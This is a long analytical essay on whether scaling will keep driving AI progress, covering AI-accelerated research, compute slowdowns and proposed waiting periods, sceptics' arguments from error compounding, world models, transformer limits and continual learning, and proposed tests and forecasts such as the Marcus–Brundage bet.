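Doubling the overall pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' work. Suppose compute and better methods used to contribute equally to progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and only labour increases, making methods improve three times as fast takes nine times the labour. Cotra reasons this way, adds that easy ideas run out sooner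 when research speeds up, and arrives at a very uncertain estimate of tenfold. Anthropic's employees informally reported about twelvefold.

Whether more labour would help depends on how well it can replace experiments. The table compares two simple assumptions, holding experiment compute constant and measuring labour, L, relative to today's level. In the "no ceiling" column, the pace of research is the square root of L. In the other column, it is 1/(0.2 + 0.8/L), which can never exceed five times today's pace.

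| Research labour | Pace, no ceiling | Pace, ceiling of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 5.0 |

The two assumptions give similar results at ten times the labour, so Anthropic's progress so far can't show which is closer to the truth, but it is evidence against a much lower ceiling. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) makes this argument against economists who expected labour to help very little unless compute growth also sped up. Davidson still considers it plausible that a compute shortage will slow research later.

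Older data also leave it unclear whether research labour can replace compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two models to figures from four AI companies for 2014 to 2024. Labour could readily replace compute in the first model but not in the second, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. That assumption seems more realistic for inventions like the transformer than for fixing bugs or writing better training problems.

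Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. A simplified calculation shows what this means. Suppose each 1% improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce another r%. The total improvement is then

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

and the process sustains itself only if r reaches 1. On Naam's estimate, r would be 0.1 to 0.2, so feedback would add 11% to 25% to progress. METR's central figures, a rise from about 1.2 to 1.9 times the old pace, correspond to an r of nearly 0.4. This is a stronger loop than Naam's, but it is still well below 1. Both sides could therefore be right that AI is speeding up research considerably and that a runaway acceleration has not begun.

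The main question is whether r will rise. It should rise as models take over more of the research, and fall as good ideas get harder to find. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) reports a calculation by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas in which each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that duplicated work and friction will increase as companies add agents. Naam argued in September that there was no sign of acceleration, but METR's report has since made that claim much harder to defend, at least for Anthropic. In a July note, two METR researchers (2026) considered bottlenecks in data, training compute and experiments, and did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. That is a reason not to rule out a long acceleration, but it isn't evidence that one will happen.

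### What would a slowdown change?

If compute growth slows, the delay to AI progress depends on how far research can make up for it. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker of METR modelled this delay in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). They assumed that growth in compute also drives progress in methods, and concluded that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute. In one case, based on OpenAI's projections of its own compute, models reached month-long tasks at 80% success seven years later than they would if the trend simply continued.

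We can apply the same rule to the current trend. If training compute grew 2.5-fold a year, like chip sales, instead of fivefold, its growth rate on a logarithmic scale would fall by 43%. The doubling time for horizons would rise from 3.6 months to 6.3, and models would take about seven months longer to reach 50% success on tasks that take a person a working month. But the rule doesn't allow for AI speeding up research without faster growth in compute, which METR now thinks happened at Anthropic. The delays estimated with this rule, including the seven-year one, are therefore probably too long.

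Companies or governments may also deliberately slow AI development. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for doing so. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. He also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

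The AI Futures Project expects the pretraining delay to make little difference. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate of 2 to 3 days' delay in dangerous capabilities, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is small because the company's other research continues, including work that will make the postponed run more effective.

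Waiting periods have a larger effect in this model because they apply to every new generation. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, at 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait. The waits slow researchers less than one might expect because they can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker.

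These forecasts use the same model, in which AI does a growing share of the research. If progress depends more on large training runs than it does in the model, postponing a run would delay progress by more than a few days.

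## Is there something that scale cannot supply?

Sceptics argue that the known methods can't produce several abilities, however much compute, data and research effort go into them. Their arguments concern how models generate text, what a transformer can compute, how much experience a model needs and whether it can keep learning after training.

### Do errors compound?

Suppose each token a language model writes has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, and that these errors are independent. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

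P = (1 − e)^n

If each step has an independent 1% chance of error, a model completes 1,000 steps correctly only 0.004% of the time. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that Yann LeCun used the formula behind this calculation in his slides to argue that language models are unreliable by design. But he called independence "a very strong assumption" in a March 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

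*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) points out that the formula also assumes that the error rate is constant and that the model never repairs an error. Repair changes the result. Suppose a model goes wrong on 1% of steps but then has a 10% chance of fixing the problem at each further step. In the long run it is on track 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or 91%, of the time, whether the task has a thousand steps or a million. *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point with the phrase "inner monologue works". Models that write out their reasoning do go back and correct it.

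Another reply is that most tokens carry little risk. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context. If only those tokens can go seriously wrong, each with a 1% chance, a 1,000-token answer succeeds 40% of the time. But if the share stays at 9%, the success rate still falls exponentially with length, to 0.01% at 10,000 tokens. It falls more slowly than that only if the number of risky tokens grows more slowly than the text. If that number grew with the square root of length, the success rate at 10,000 tokens would be about 6%. Arbuzov and colleagues expect slower growth of this kind but acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities together on one benchmark.

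The experiments partly support each side. Models that answered without reasoning made more errors after seeing their own mistakes, which is worse than LeCun's formula assumes, but reasoning before answering removed this effect. Sinha and colleagues also use the formula to show that a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly extend the length of task a model can complete. The length at which success falls to 50% is about 0.69/e, so lowering e, the error rate per step, from 1% to 0.1% extends that length from 69 steps to 693.

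Voting lowers the error rate per step even faster. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, the system kept asking for a move until one answer led every other by k votes. If a model is right with probability p and always makes the same mistake otherwise, the chance of choosing the right answer is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If each vote is correct 99% of the time, requiring a lead of four votes reduces the error rate per step from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100 million, and a task of a million steps then succeeds 99% of the time. However, people had divided the task into steps in advance, and finding a good division is often the hard part of a real project.

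Current models are strong evidence against the simple formula. They now succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. If an agent writes a million tokens during such a task, and its errors are independent and can't be repaired, it would have to make fewer than one error per 1.4 million tokens to succeed that often. Models make mistakes far more often than that, so they must be repairing many of them.

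LeCun's argument is stronger for work in which a model rarely detects its mistakes. If the 10% chance of repair in the earlier example fell to 0.1%, the model would be on track only 9% of the time in the long run. A failed software test reveals an error immediately, but a model gets no such signal when it chooses a poor research question. GPT-6 Astra likewise did not detect its token-limit blunder.

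### Does reasoning need a model of the physical world?

LeCun also argues that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world, because nobody needs to write down that a cup falls when you let go of it. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, by LeCun's estimate, has taken in roughly 10¹⁵ bytes through vision alone. At four bytes per token, that is about as much data as all 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text.

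Bytes are a poor measure of knowledge, though, since most of what we see in one moment is the same as in the last. And people who are blind from birth learn to reason as well as anyone else. LeCun could reply that touch provides a similar amount of data, so their example doesn't show that a mind can do without the senses altogether.

LeCun wants to replace text prediction with a world model, which predicts the effects of actions. A system could then plan by searching for actions that lead to a goal state. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun explains why such a system should not predict every detail. A language model can assign a probability to each possible next token, but nobody can do the same for every possible next frame of a video. LeCun's design, JEPA, therefore learns a compressed description of its input and predicts in terms of that description. Given video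 of a tree in the wind, a JEPA could predict that the tree will stay where it is without predicting the position of each leaf.

Some evidence suggests that the approach works. Transformer reports that a robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved objects on command without having seen those objects before. But the head of Odyssey, a company that builds world models, compares today's general-purpose ones to GPT-2. These models also need far more data, and video of people doing everyday tasks is harder to collect than text. Even if LeCun is right about the design, scaling it will probably matter a lot.

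Language models may already build world models. In 2022, researchers trained a small GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, and found that its internal activity represented the board. In a later experiment, transformers learned to give nearly flawless driving directions in New York City, but the map implied by their internal representations contained nonsensical routes. Predicting text can thus produce an accurate world model or a poor one that works on familiar cases but might fail on others, such as when a driver has to take a detour.

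In the 2024 interview, LeCun said that language models could not plan, and that systems that could would have an extremely different blueprint. Six months later, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1. It still predicted one token at a time, but reinforcement learning had taught it to explore and revise. LeCun now describes models that search through candidate answers as "no longer pure LLMs". That fairly describes how they work, but it makes his original claim much weaker, because developers built them by extending language models rather than replacing them.

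### What can a transformer compute?

LeCun's argument that language models can't plan rested partly on the fact that a transformer does the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the question is. Theorists have worked out that, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, an answer it gives immediately can use only a fixed number of rounds of parallel work. Some problems seem to need more rounds as they get longer. For example, the obvious way to find where a ball ends up after a long series of cup swaps is to follow the swaps one by one.

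If the model writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result when it produces the next token, which gives it another round of computation. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves how much this helps for different numbers of intermediate tokens.

| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | Example for n = 1,000 | Problems an idealised transformer can solve |
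|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only those in a small class called TC⁰, which a fixed number of parallel rounds can solve |
| About log n | 10 | At most slightly more |
| About n | 1,000 | Also every problem that needs only a fixed number of memory states, such as following the cups |
| Any fixed power of n | 1,000,000 for n² | Exactly those an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is some fixed power of n |

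The last row means that a transformer with enough intermediate tokens can solve every problem that computer scientists usually consider tractable. The theorems therefore limit a model that answers at once, but not language models in general.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder version of the cup problem, in which each step applies one of 60 rearrangements of five objects. Small transformers that wrote down the running result were right at every length tested, up to 128 steps. When the researchers erased this text before the answer, accuracy fell to 1 in 60, the rate for guessing. The paper also proves that filler text can't replace the written steps on such tasks. This helps explain why some experiments find that the content of a model's reasoning hardly matters. Rows of dots may work as well as written reasoning if the model could have solved the problem without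 the intermediate results.

He and colleagues also erased the written reasoning of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on two mathematics tests, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling the tokens lowered it as much as erasing everything. These results are harder to interpret, because nobody knows how well a transformer could do on these tests without written steps. A finished solution also often states the answer, so part of the loss may come from deleting that answer.

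The theorems differ from practice in several ways. The limits apply as inputs grow without bound, but real inputs have a finite length. A network could combine the cup swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, covering about a million swaps in 20 rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal's positive results also assume a slightly modified transformer, and the number of tokens required may be impractical. They show that a transformer can use about n² intermediate tokens to decide whether one point in a graph leads to another, where n is the input length. For an input of 1,000 tokens, that is a million tokens, about four times the 256,000-token limit that *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives as an example for real models.

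A transformer may never learn the parameters that would let it solve a problem. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model trained on short written solutions can write correct solutions that are much longer. In its idealised account of learning, a model with a fixed vocabulary can be expected to do so only for problems in TC⁰, which is also the limit for transformers that write no steps, so the benefit of written steps disappears. The benefit returns if the vocabulary grows with the size of the problem and the model uses special tokens to label each place in memory and records every change of value. Using similar labels and records in prompts also improved the results of existing language models. The barrier therefore depends on how the model writes its steps, which developers can change.

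Other proofs concern reliability. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists five problems said to persist however large models become, including hallucination and worsening reasoning. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) gives a more precise limit, which is the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input can resolve. Suppose an editor prefers one of four headlines, all equally likely, and the instructions rule out two. The instructions have resolved one of two bits of uncertainty, so the ceiling is 50%. Neither a model nor a human writer can do better without more information. For a formal proof, the ceiling is 100%. Because this limit applies to people too, it can't explain why models judge research proposals worse than experts who read the same proposals.

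### How much experience does learning take?

Children learn language from far fewer words than models do. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) puts the amount at about 10 million words in the first two to five years and 100 million by age 12. Developers train current models on trillions of words, and 10 trillion is 100,000 times what a 12-year-old has heard.

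*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes the BabyLM challenge, which asks researchers to train the best model they can on fewer than 100 million words, or fewer than 10 million in its stricter version. *Baby Scale* (2026) trains models on transcripts of what individual children heard between the ages of 6 and 36 months. The models' grammar improved acceptably with more data. Their knowledge of meaning and of the world improved less than in models trained on synthetic text, perhaps because the models, unlike the children, could not see what people were talking about.

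One reply is that children don't start from nothing. In *Will scaling work?*, Patel (2023) imagines a debate between a believer and a sceptic, in which the believer argues that the genome distils hundreds of millions of years of evolution. The human genome could hold at most about 750 megabytes, far too little for a training set but perhaps enough for good learning rules and a few useful instincts. This makes the gap less surprising, but developers would still have to find those rules to close it.

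The believer also says that much of the text is irrelevant to reasoning. A model learns dozens of languages and the knowledge of thousands of professions, which no child does. We should therefore compare how much extra experience a model and a person each need to learn something new after a general education. By that measure, GPT-6 Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3, where it needed fewer actions than people to master unfamiliar games.

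Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the problem is more basic. "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people," he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. Generalising here means succeeding on cases that differ from the training data. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he expected another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform what models can do.

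The proofs of 2026 are evidence against a broad reading of Sutskever's claim, since the models had no solutions to copy. But they don't refute it, because a model can prove a new theorem after far more practice than any mathematician has had. Poor generalisation matters little in a field where developers can generate millions of practice problems, but much more where experience is scarce, as with a rare disease that has 50 known patients or the habits of one company.

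### Learning on the job

A new employee is often more trouble than help for the first few weeks, then improves by making mistakes and learning how the company works. A language model's parameters, by contrast, normally stay fixed once it is in use. In a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Dwarkesh Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one try, sending them away after a mistake, and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. No student would learn to play this way, even with good notes.

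Sutskever considers continual learning central to human intelligence. In a passage quoted in timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), he says that a human being lacks a huge amount of knowledge and that "we rely on continual learning". On this view, developers should aim for a system that can learn any job, like a brilliant 15-year-old, rather than one that already knows every job.

Richard Sutton told Patel in a September 2025 interview that language models learn what people would say, not what happens when the models act, so they have no way to learn from unexpected outcomes in the world. Sutton's former student David Silver has raised more than $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build systems that learn from their own experience without imitating human data.

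Defenders of the current approach reply that a model can learn within its context, the text it can read while working, and can save notes to look up later. But notes are an imperfect substitute for memory. GPT-6 Astra scored much lower on ARC-AGI-3 when it had to rely on them. Context is also limited. Someone who reads and writes 10,000 words on each of 250 working days gets through about 3.3 million tokens in a year, 13 times the 256,000-token limit mentioned earlier.

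Developers could instead keep updating the parameters, but new training tends to overwrite old knowledge. Jessy Lin and colleagues measured this in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). When they trained a model on new facts in the usual way, its score on an older set of questions fell by 89%. When they updated only the few memory entries that mattered most for the new facts, the model learned as much, but its score fell by only 11%.

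In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Idan Shenfeld and colleagues showed a model a worked demonstration in its prompt, then trained the same model to give the improved answers without the demonstration. The model learned several skills in turn without getting worse at the earlier ones. That is far less than a person learns in a year at a job, but it suggests that forgetting is an engineering problem on which researchers are making progress.

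Dario Amodei argued in a February 2026 interview with Patel that continual learning may not be a barrier, because broad training and longer contexts could be enough. His argument is most plausible for work that resembles what other people have written about, and least plausible where the useful knowledge exists only inside one organisation and changes every month.

### The case that scale is enough

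Sutton doubts that language models are the way forward, but he wrote the essay that their defenders cite most often. *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) drew on the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where building in human knowledge helped at first but methods that relied on more computation eventually did better. Sutton thinks the lesson may now count against language models because they depend on a supply of human text, while their defenders think it favours them because nobody has to write the knowledge in by hand.

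The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen turned this history into a prediction about neural networks in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written after the release of GPT-3. Branwen argued that small networks can do well by learning shallow patterns, but that these stop being enough as a network grows and trains on more varied data. The network then learns general methods such as abstraction and reasoning, without anyone designing them, because they are the easiest way to lower the remaining error. On this view, the brain too is mostly a large, well-trained network with no special ingredient for intelligence.

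Patel's believer also cites the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who found that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. Evolution may therefore have produced human intelligence largely by enlarging a design that already worked. But neuron counts can't show whether the design changed in small, important ways, and language and culture gave humans a kind of training that other primates lack.

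Sceptics object that a compressed body of knowledge isn't the same as the ability to compress. Einstein was intelligent because he could work out relativity, and knowing the finished theory didn't make him more so. In a language model, the training procedure makes the discoveries, and the model may just store them. This objection was good in 2023, when models mostly answered from what they had learned, but it is weaker now that models find new proofs while their parameters stay fixed.

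Jared Kaplan and Amodei, who worked together on the 2020 scaling laws before co-founding Anthropic, rely more on scaling's track record. Loss has fallen smoothly over many orders of magnitude of compute, and predicted obstacles have repeatedly been overcome. When Patel asked Amodei in 2023 whether a shortage of data would stop progress, Amodei replied, "My guess is that this will not be a blocker." Kaplan said in a 2025 talk that when a scaling law seems to fail, the first explanation to consider is a mistake in the training. Some RL plateaus did disappear when researchers fixed faulty recipes, but someone who always blames the training will never conclude that the law has failed.

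### What do researchers think?

Most AI researchers have doubted that scale is enough. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of those surveyed, 76% said that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence.

Researchers also seem to misjudge one another's views on scaling. In an earlier survey, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Julian Michael and colleagues asked specialists in language technology whether scaling up existing techniques would solve practically any important problem in their field. Only 17% agreed, but respondents guessed that 47% would.

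These surveys are weak evidence about what scaling can do. People who volunteer for a survey may differ from those who don't. Academics rarely get to train the largest models, but employees of AI companies have a financial reason to be optimistic. "Current approaches" is also ambiguous. A respondent who had only pretraining in mind could have answered "unlikely" in the AAAI survey and still expected RL on written reasoning to succeed. Both surveys came before any language model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so the same people might answer differently now.

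### Can the middle view fail a test?

Many people hold a position between these two, that scaling works as long as researchers keep finding new methods. Hassabis holds a version of it, giving even odds that one or two ideas are missing. Patel's own conclusion in 2023 was similar. He gave a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would together produce general AI by 2040.

The middle view fits the past decade well. Patel's sceptic extrapolated from the scaling laws and estimated that a model able to write a scientific paper would need about 10³⁵ operations, 200 million times the largest publicly known training run. By October 2026, a model was writing original mathematics papers. Developers don't publish the compute behind such models, but it must be far below 10³⁵ operations. RL and long reasoning produced abilities that the sceptic had assumed would require larger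 pretraining runs.

The middle view is hard to test because it would fit almost any other decade too. Its defenders can explain continued improvement by saying that the new methods arrived, and a halt by saying that they haven't arrived yet. They never have to say which method is missing or how long it may take to arrive. Some sceptics protect their position in a similar way, by deciding after each success that the system was no longer a pure language model.

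To make the middle view testable, its supporters would have to make a specific prediction in advance. They could name an ability, such as learning a job over several months, that the methods of December 2026 will not produce at ten or a hundred times the compute. A developer who got that ability by scaling alone would prove them wrong. They could also say how soon they expect a new method, and a long enough delay would count against them. Without such a prediction, the middle view isn't a forecast, though it is still good advice to spend a research budget on both compute and new ideas.

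## What evidence would count for or against continued scaling?

An observation helps decide between supporters of the scale-suffices claim and sceptics only if the two sides gave it different probabilities beforehand. Suppose we start out thinking that each side is equally likely to be right. Supporters give some result an 80% chance, sceptics give it 40%, and it happens. The chance that the supporters are right is now

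(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67

so our confidence in scaling rises from 50% to 67%. If the result doesn't happen, the two probabilities to compare are 20% and 60%, and our confidence falls to 25%. Only the ratio between the probabilities matters. If both sides had said 80%, the result would change nothing, however impressive it was.

An outcome that both sides thought unlikely can still be evidence for one of them. In 2022, a tournament asked 169 people for forecasts on AI and other subjects. They included experts in the field and superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting world events. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. The experts' probability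 was 3.7 times as high, so someone who had trusted the two groups equally on AI should now be 79% confident that the experts had the better view.

The experts also did better on three language model benchmarks, by ratios of 2.2 to 3.5. Multiplying all four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1, but that is valid only if the four results were independent. Faster progress in language models generally could have produced all four, so the evidence is much weaker than those odds suggest. For the same reason, twenty rising benchmarks should not count as twenty separate pieces of evidence for scaling.

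### Why another solved benchmark says little

Most sceptics now expect models to solve public benchmarks, because developers can train on similar problems. If supporters of scaling think there is a 95% chance that models will solve the next benchmark within a year, and sceptics think there is a 90% chance, then seeing models solve it would raise our confidence in scaling only from 50% to 51%. We would learn more if models failed, because our confidence would then drop from 50% to 33%.

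Secret or unsolved problems prevent contamination, but they can't show which side is right when both predict the same results. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* open-problems benchmark consists of mathematics that no human has solved, but after the proofs of 2026 both sides expect models to solve more of it. Yudkowsky's reaction to the Riemann proof, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, was that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the result amazing but attributed it partly to formal verification, which is hard to achieve outside mathematics. They disagree sharply about what the proof means for the world, but both would expect further success on testable problems, so we need results from other kinds of work to tell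 who is right.

### Tests on which the two sides disagree

| Test | What supporters expect | What sceptics expect |
|---|---|---|
| Models of several sizes, trained with one fixed recipe and scored on unpublished reasoning tasks | Scores rise steadily with size | Loss keeps falling, but scores level off |
| A new kind of task, tried before developers can train for it | Newer models do better from the start | All models start low and improve only after practice |
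| More RL on checkable tasks, followed by open-ended work | The open-ended work improves too | It barely changes |
| Examples needed to learn a new skill | The number falls towards the human one as models grow | It stays far above the human one |
| Laboratories short of chips | They fall further behind if their share of compute shrinks | Their position depends mainly on ideas |

For the first test, a developer could train five models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and keep the data, the RL procedure and the limit on written reasoning the same. The four smaller models together would add only 11% to the compute needed for the largest. With 400 test tasks and a success rate near 50%, each score has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so a gain of 5 points between neighbouring models could be due to chance. But the average gain per tenfold increase in compute, estimated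 from all five models, has a standard error of only 0.8 points. The developer should also publish a forecast for the largest model before training it.

Steady progress can look like a plateau when scores are low. Todd (2026) admits in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* to making bad forecasts by overlooking that, on a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

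Results on new kinds of task can be hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra's success on the games that ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) had introduced six months earlier could reflect greater general ability or training on similar games. To tell which, researchers could test old and new models on the same day, using an unannounced format. If the newer models do better although none was trained on the format, their general ability has grown. The designers should choose tasks that people find easy, and should not test them on current models first. If they keep only the tasks that today's models fail, the selection will make every first score low, as the sceptics predict.

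To test whether RL on mathematics and programming also improves open-ended work, a developer could train several versions of one base model, each with more of that RL than the last. An editor would put research plans from every version, along with plans by people, into the same style so that polish doesn't affect the ratings. Experts would then rate the plans without knowing who or what wrote them.

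Forecasting world events is a useful intermediate case because it needs judgement and the answers can be checked, but only later. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares the ten best forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters in tournaments on Metaculus. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 but by only 0.26 in summer 2026, a gap that could easily be chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew an earlier judgement that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. These results count against the idea that models improve only where a program can check the answer at once. But developers can train models on old questions whose outcomes are known, so forecasting doesn't test whether gains transfer to work that is never scored.

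For the fourth test, researchers could invent a notation after the models finish training and count how many worked examples each model needs to reach 90% accuracy. People would learn from the same examples. The rate of improvement matters as well as its direction. Suppose people need 10 examples, the smallest model needs 1,000, and the number halves with each tenfold increase in compute. Larger models would keep improving, but matching people would take more than four million times the smallest model's compute, so scaling alone would not close the gap in practice.

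Chip shortages provide a natural experiment. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project put Chinese models about seven months behind the best American ones on the ECI, and guessed that China had about 12% of AI compute. If effective compute grows 14-fold a year, a Chinese developer that has an eighth of the leader's compute and knows all the same methods should be nine or ten months behind. The actual lag is roughly what supporters of scaling would predict, but this is weak evidence, because outsiders don't know how much compute each company uses and a developer can also catch up by training on a stronger rival's answers. A change in the lag would be more informative. If the developer's share of compute halved and nothing else changed, it should fall about three months further behind.

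### What would count against scaling

One training run with a higher loss than expected could easily result from a fault in training. If several companies with different recipes all missed their published forecasts by more than the stated error, and could not fix the problem, supporters of continued scaling would have much more trouble explaining it. They would also have trouble if loss kept falling across the fixed-recipe series while reasoning scores stayed flat, because their argument depends on better prediction leading to better reasoning.

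A lasting gap between models and people on new kinds of task would also count against continued scaling, but both sides should agree in advance on what "lasting" means. Few supporters of scaling would predict that models would still trail ordinary people on some simple new format after two years and a tenfold increase in compute.

A model's failure on one puzzle is almost worthless as evidence, because both sides expect every model to fail at something. If supporters of scaling put the chance of such a failure at 95% and sceptics put it at 99%, seeing one lowers our confidence in scaling from 50% to 49%. A delayed model is also weak evidence, since companies delay models because they lack chips, need to fix a fault or, like Anthropic in November, choose to wait. Suppose a delay has a 30% chance if the supporters are right and a 35% chance if the sceptics are. One delay would lower our confidence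 from 50% to 46%, but ten with independent causes would lower it to 18%, so a long run of delays would deserve attention.

### Marcus's forecasts and the bet with Brundage

Gary Marcus has made more dated forecasts than most sceptics. In June 2022, after Elon Musk said that AGI would probably exist by 2029, Wadhwa and Marcus offered to bet against it in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. That forecast is still open. Musk later predicted AI "smarter than any one human" by about the end of 2025. Marcus's *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* recounts that he publicly rejected this prediction and that an investor offered to raise the proposed stake to $10 million. The date passed without such a system, so Marcus was right.

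Marcus's predictions about mathematics were less accurate. Todd reports that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the recent progress, and that Marcus dismissed Schmidt's July 2025 forecast as "pure fantasy". After the Riemann proof, Marcus pointed to his own 2024 prediction that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other fields. He seems to have been right about where progress would be fastest but wrong about how far it would go. In the same article, Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which led to little outside chess. The comparison implies that the proof will lead to little outside mathematics. The transfer test could check this forecast, but Marcus attached no date to it.

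Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predictions* lets traders bet on Marcus's predictions for 2029, but some of them will be weak evidence about scaling even if they come true. One is that pure language models will still make stupid errors. Many supporters of scaling expect that too, and people could argue for years about what counts as a stupid error or a pure language model.

The clearest test is the bet that Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on 30 December 2024. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027:

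- follow a new film's plot, characters and jokes
- do the same for a new novel, beyond the literal text
- write accurate, engaging short biographies and obituaries
- master the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description
- write Pulitzer-calibre books
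- write Oscar-calibre screenplays
- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
- turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

AI must write the books and screenplays and make the discoveries with little or no human help. Brundage can fail on two of these three, but only if he succeeds at everything else.

If Marcus loses the bet, he will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice, and if Brundage loses, he will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Brundage's side of the bet makes sense only for someone at least 91% sure of winning. The stakes don't show how confident Marcus was, as both men point out. An early forecast by 54 people on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. If we use 91% as the probability of a Brundage win on his own view and 17% as a sceptic's, a win would multiply the odds in favour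 of Brundage's view by about 5, and a loss would divide them by about 9.

The bet is still open, although some tasks look close to settled. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the video game task, and models have already produced long computer-checked proofs. Marcus and Brundage made the proof task easier after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. The judges would choose 20 papers that build on results already in formal libraries, or nearly ready to be added, and the AI would have to convert all 20 into a form a computer can check. Marcus and Brundage announced the change openly and well before the deadline, so it is a fair clarification.

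The judges may find the discovery task much harder to settle. Marcus insists that Claude could not have proved the Riemann hypothesis without Alpöge's extensive guidance, and if he is right, the proof would not count. OpenAI's results from single prompts needed less help, but the judges would still have to decide whether any of them shifts a paradigm.

### "Situational Awareness" and "AI 2027"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was plausible if the growth in compute and efficiency continued. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of the essay's major predictions as three on track, one clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two open and two too early to judge. These grades are one person's judgement, but the scorecard states in advance what evidence would reverse each one.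 The date for the main prediction, AGI by 2027, is still a year away.

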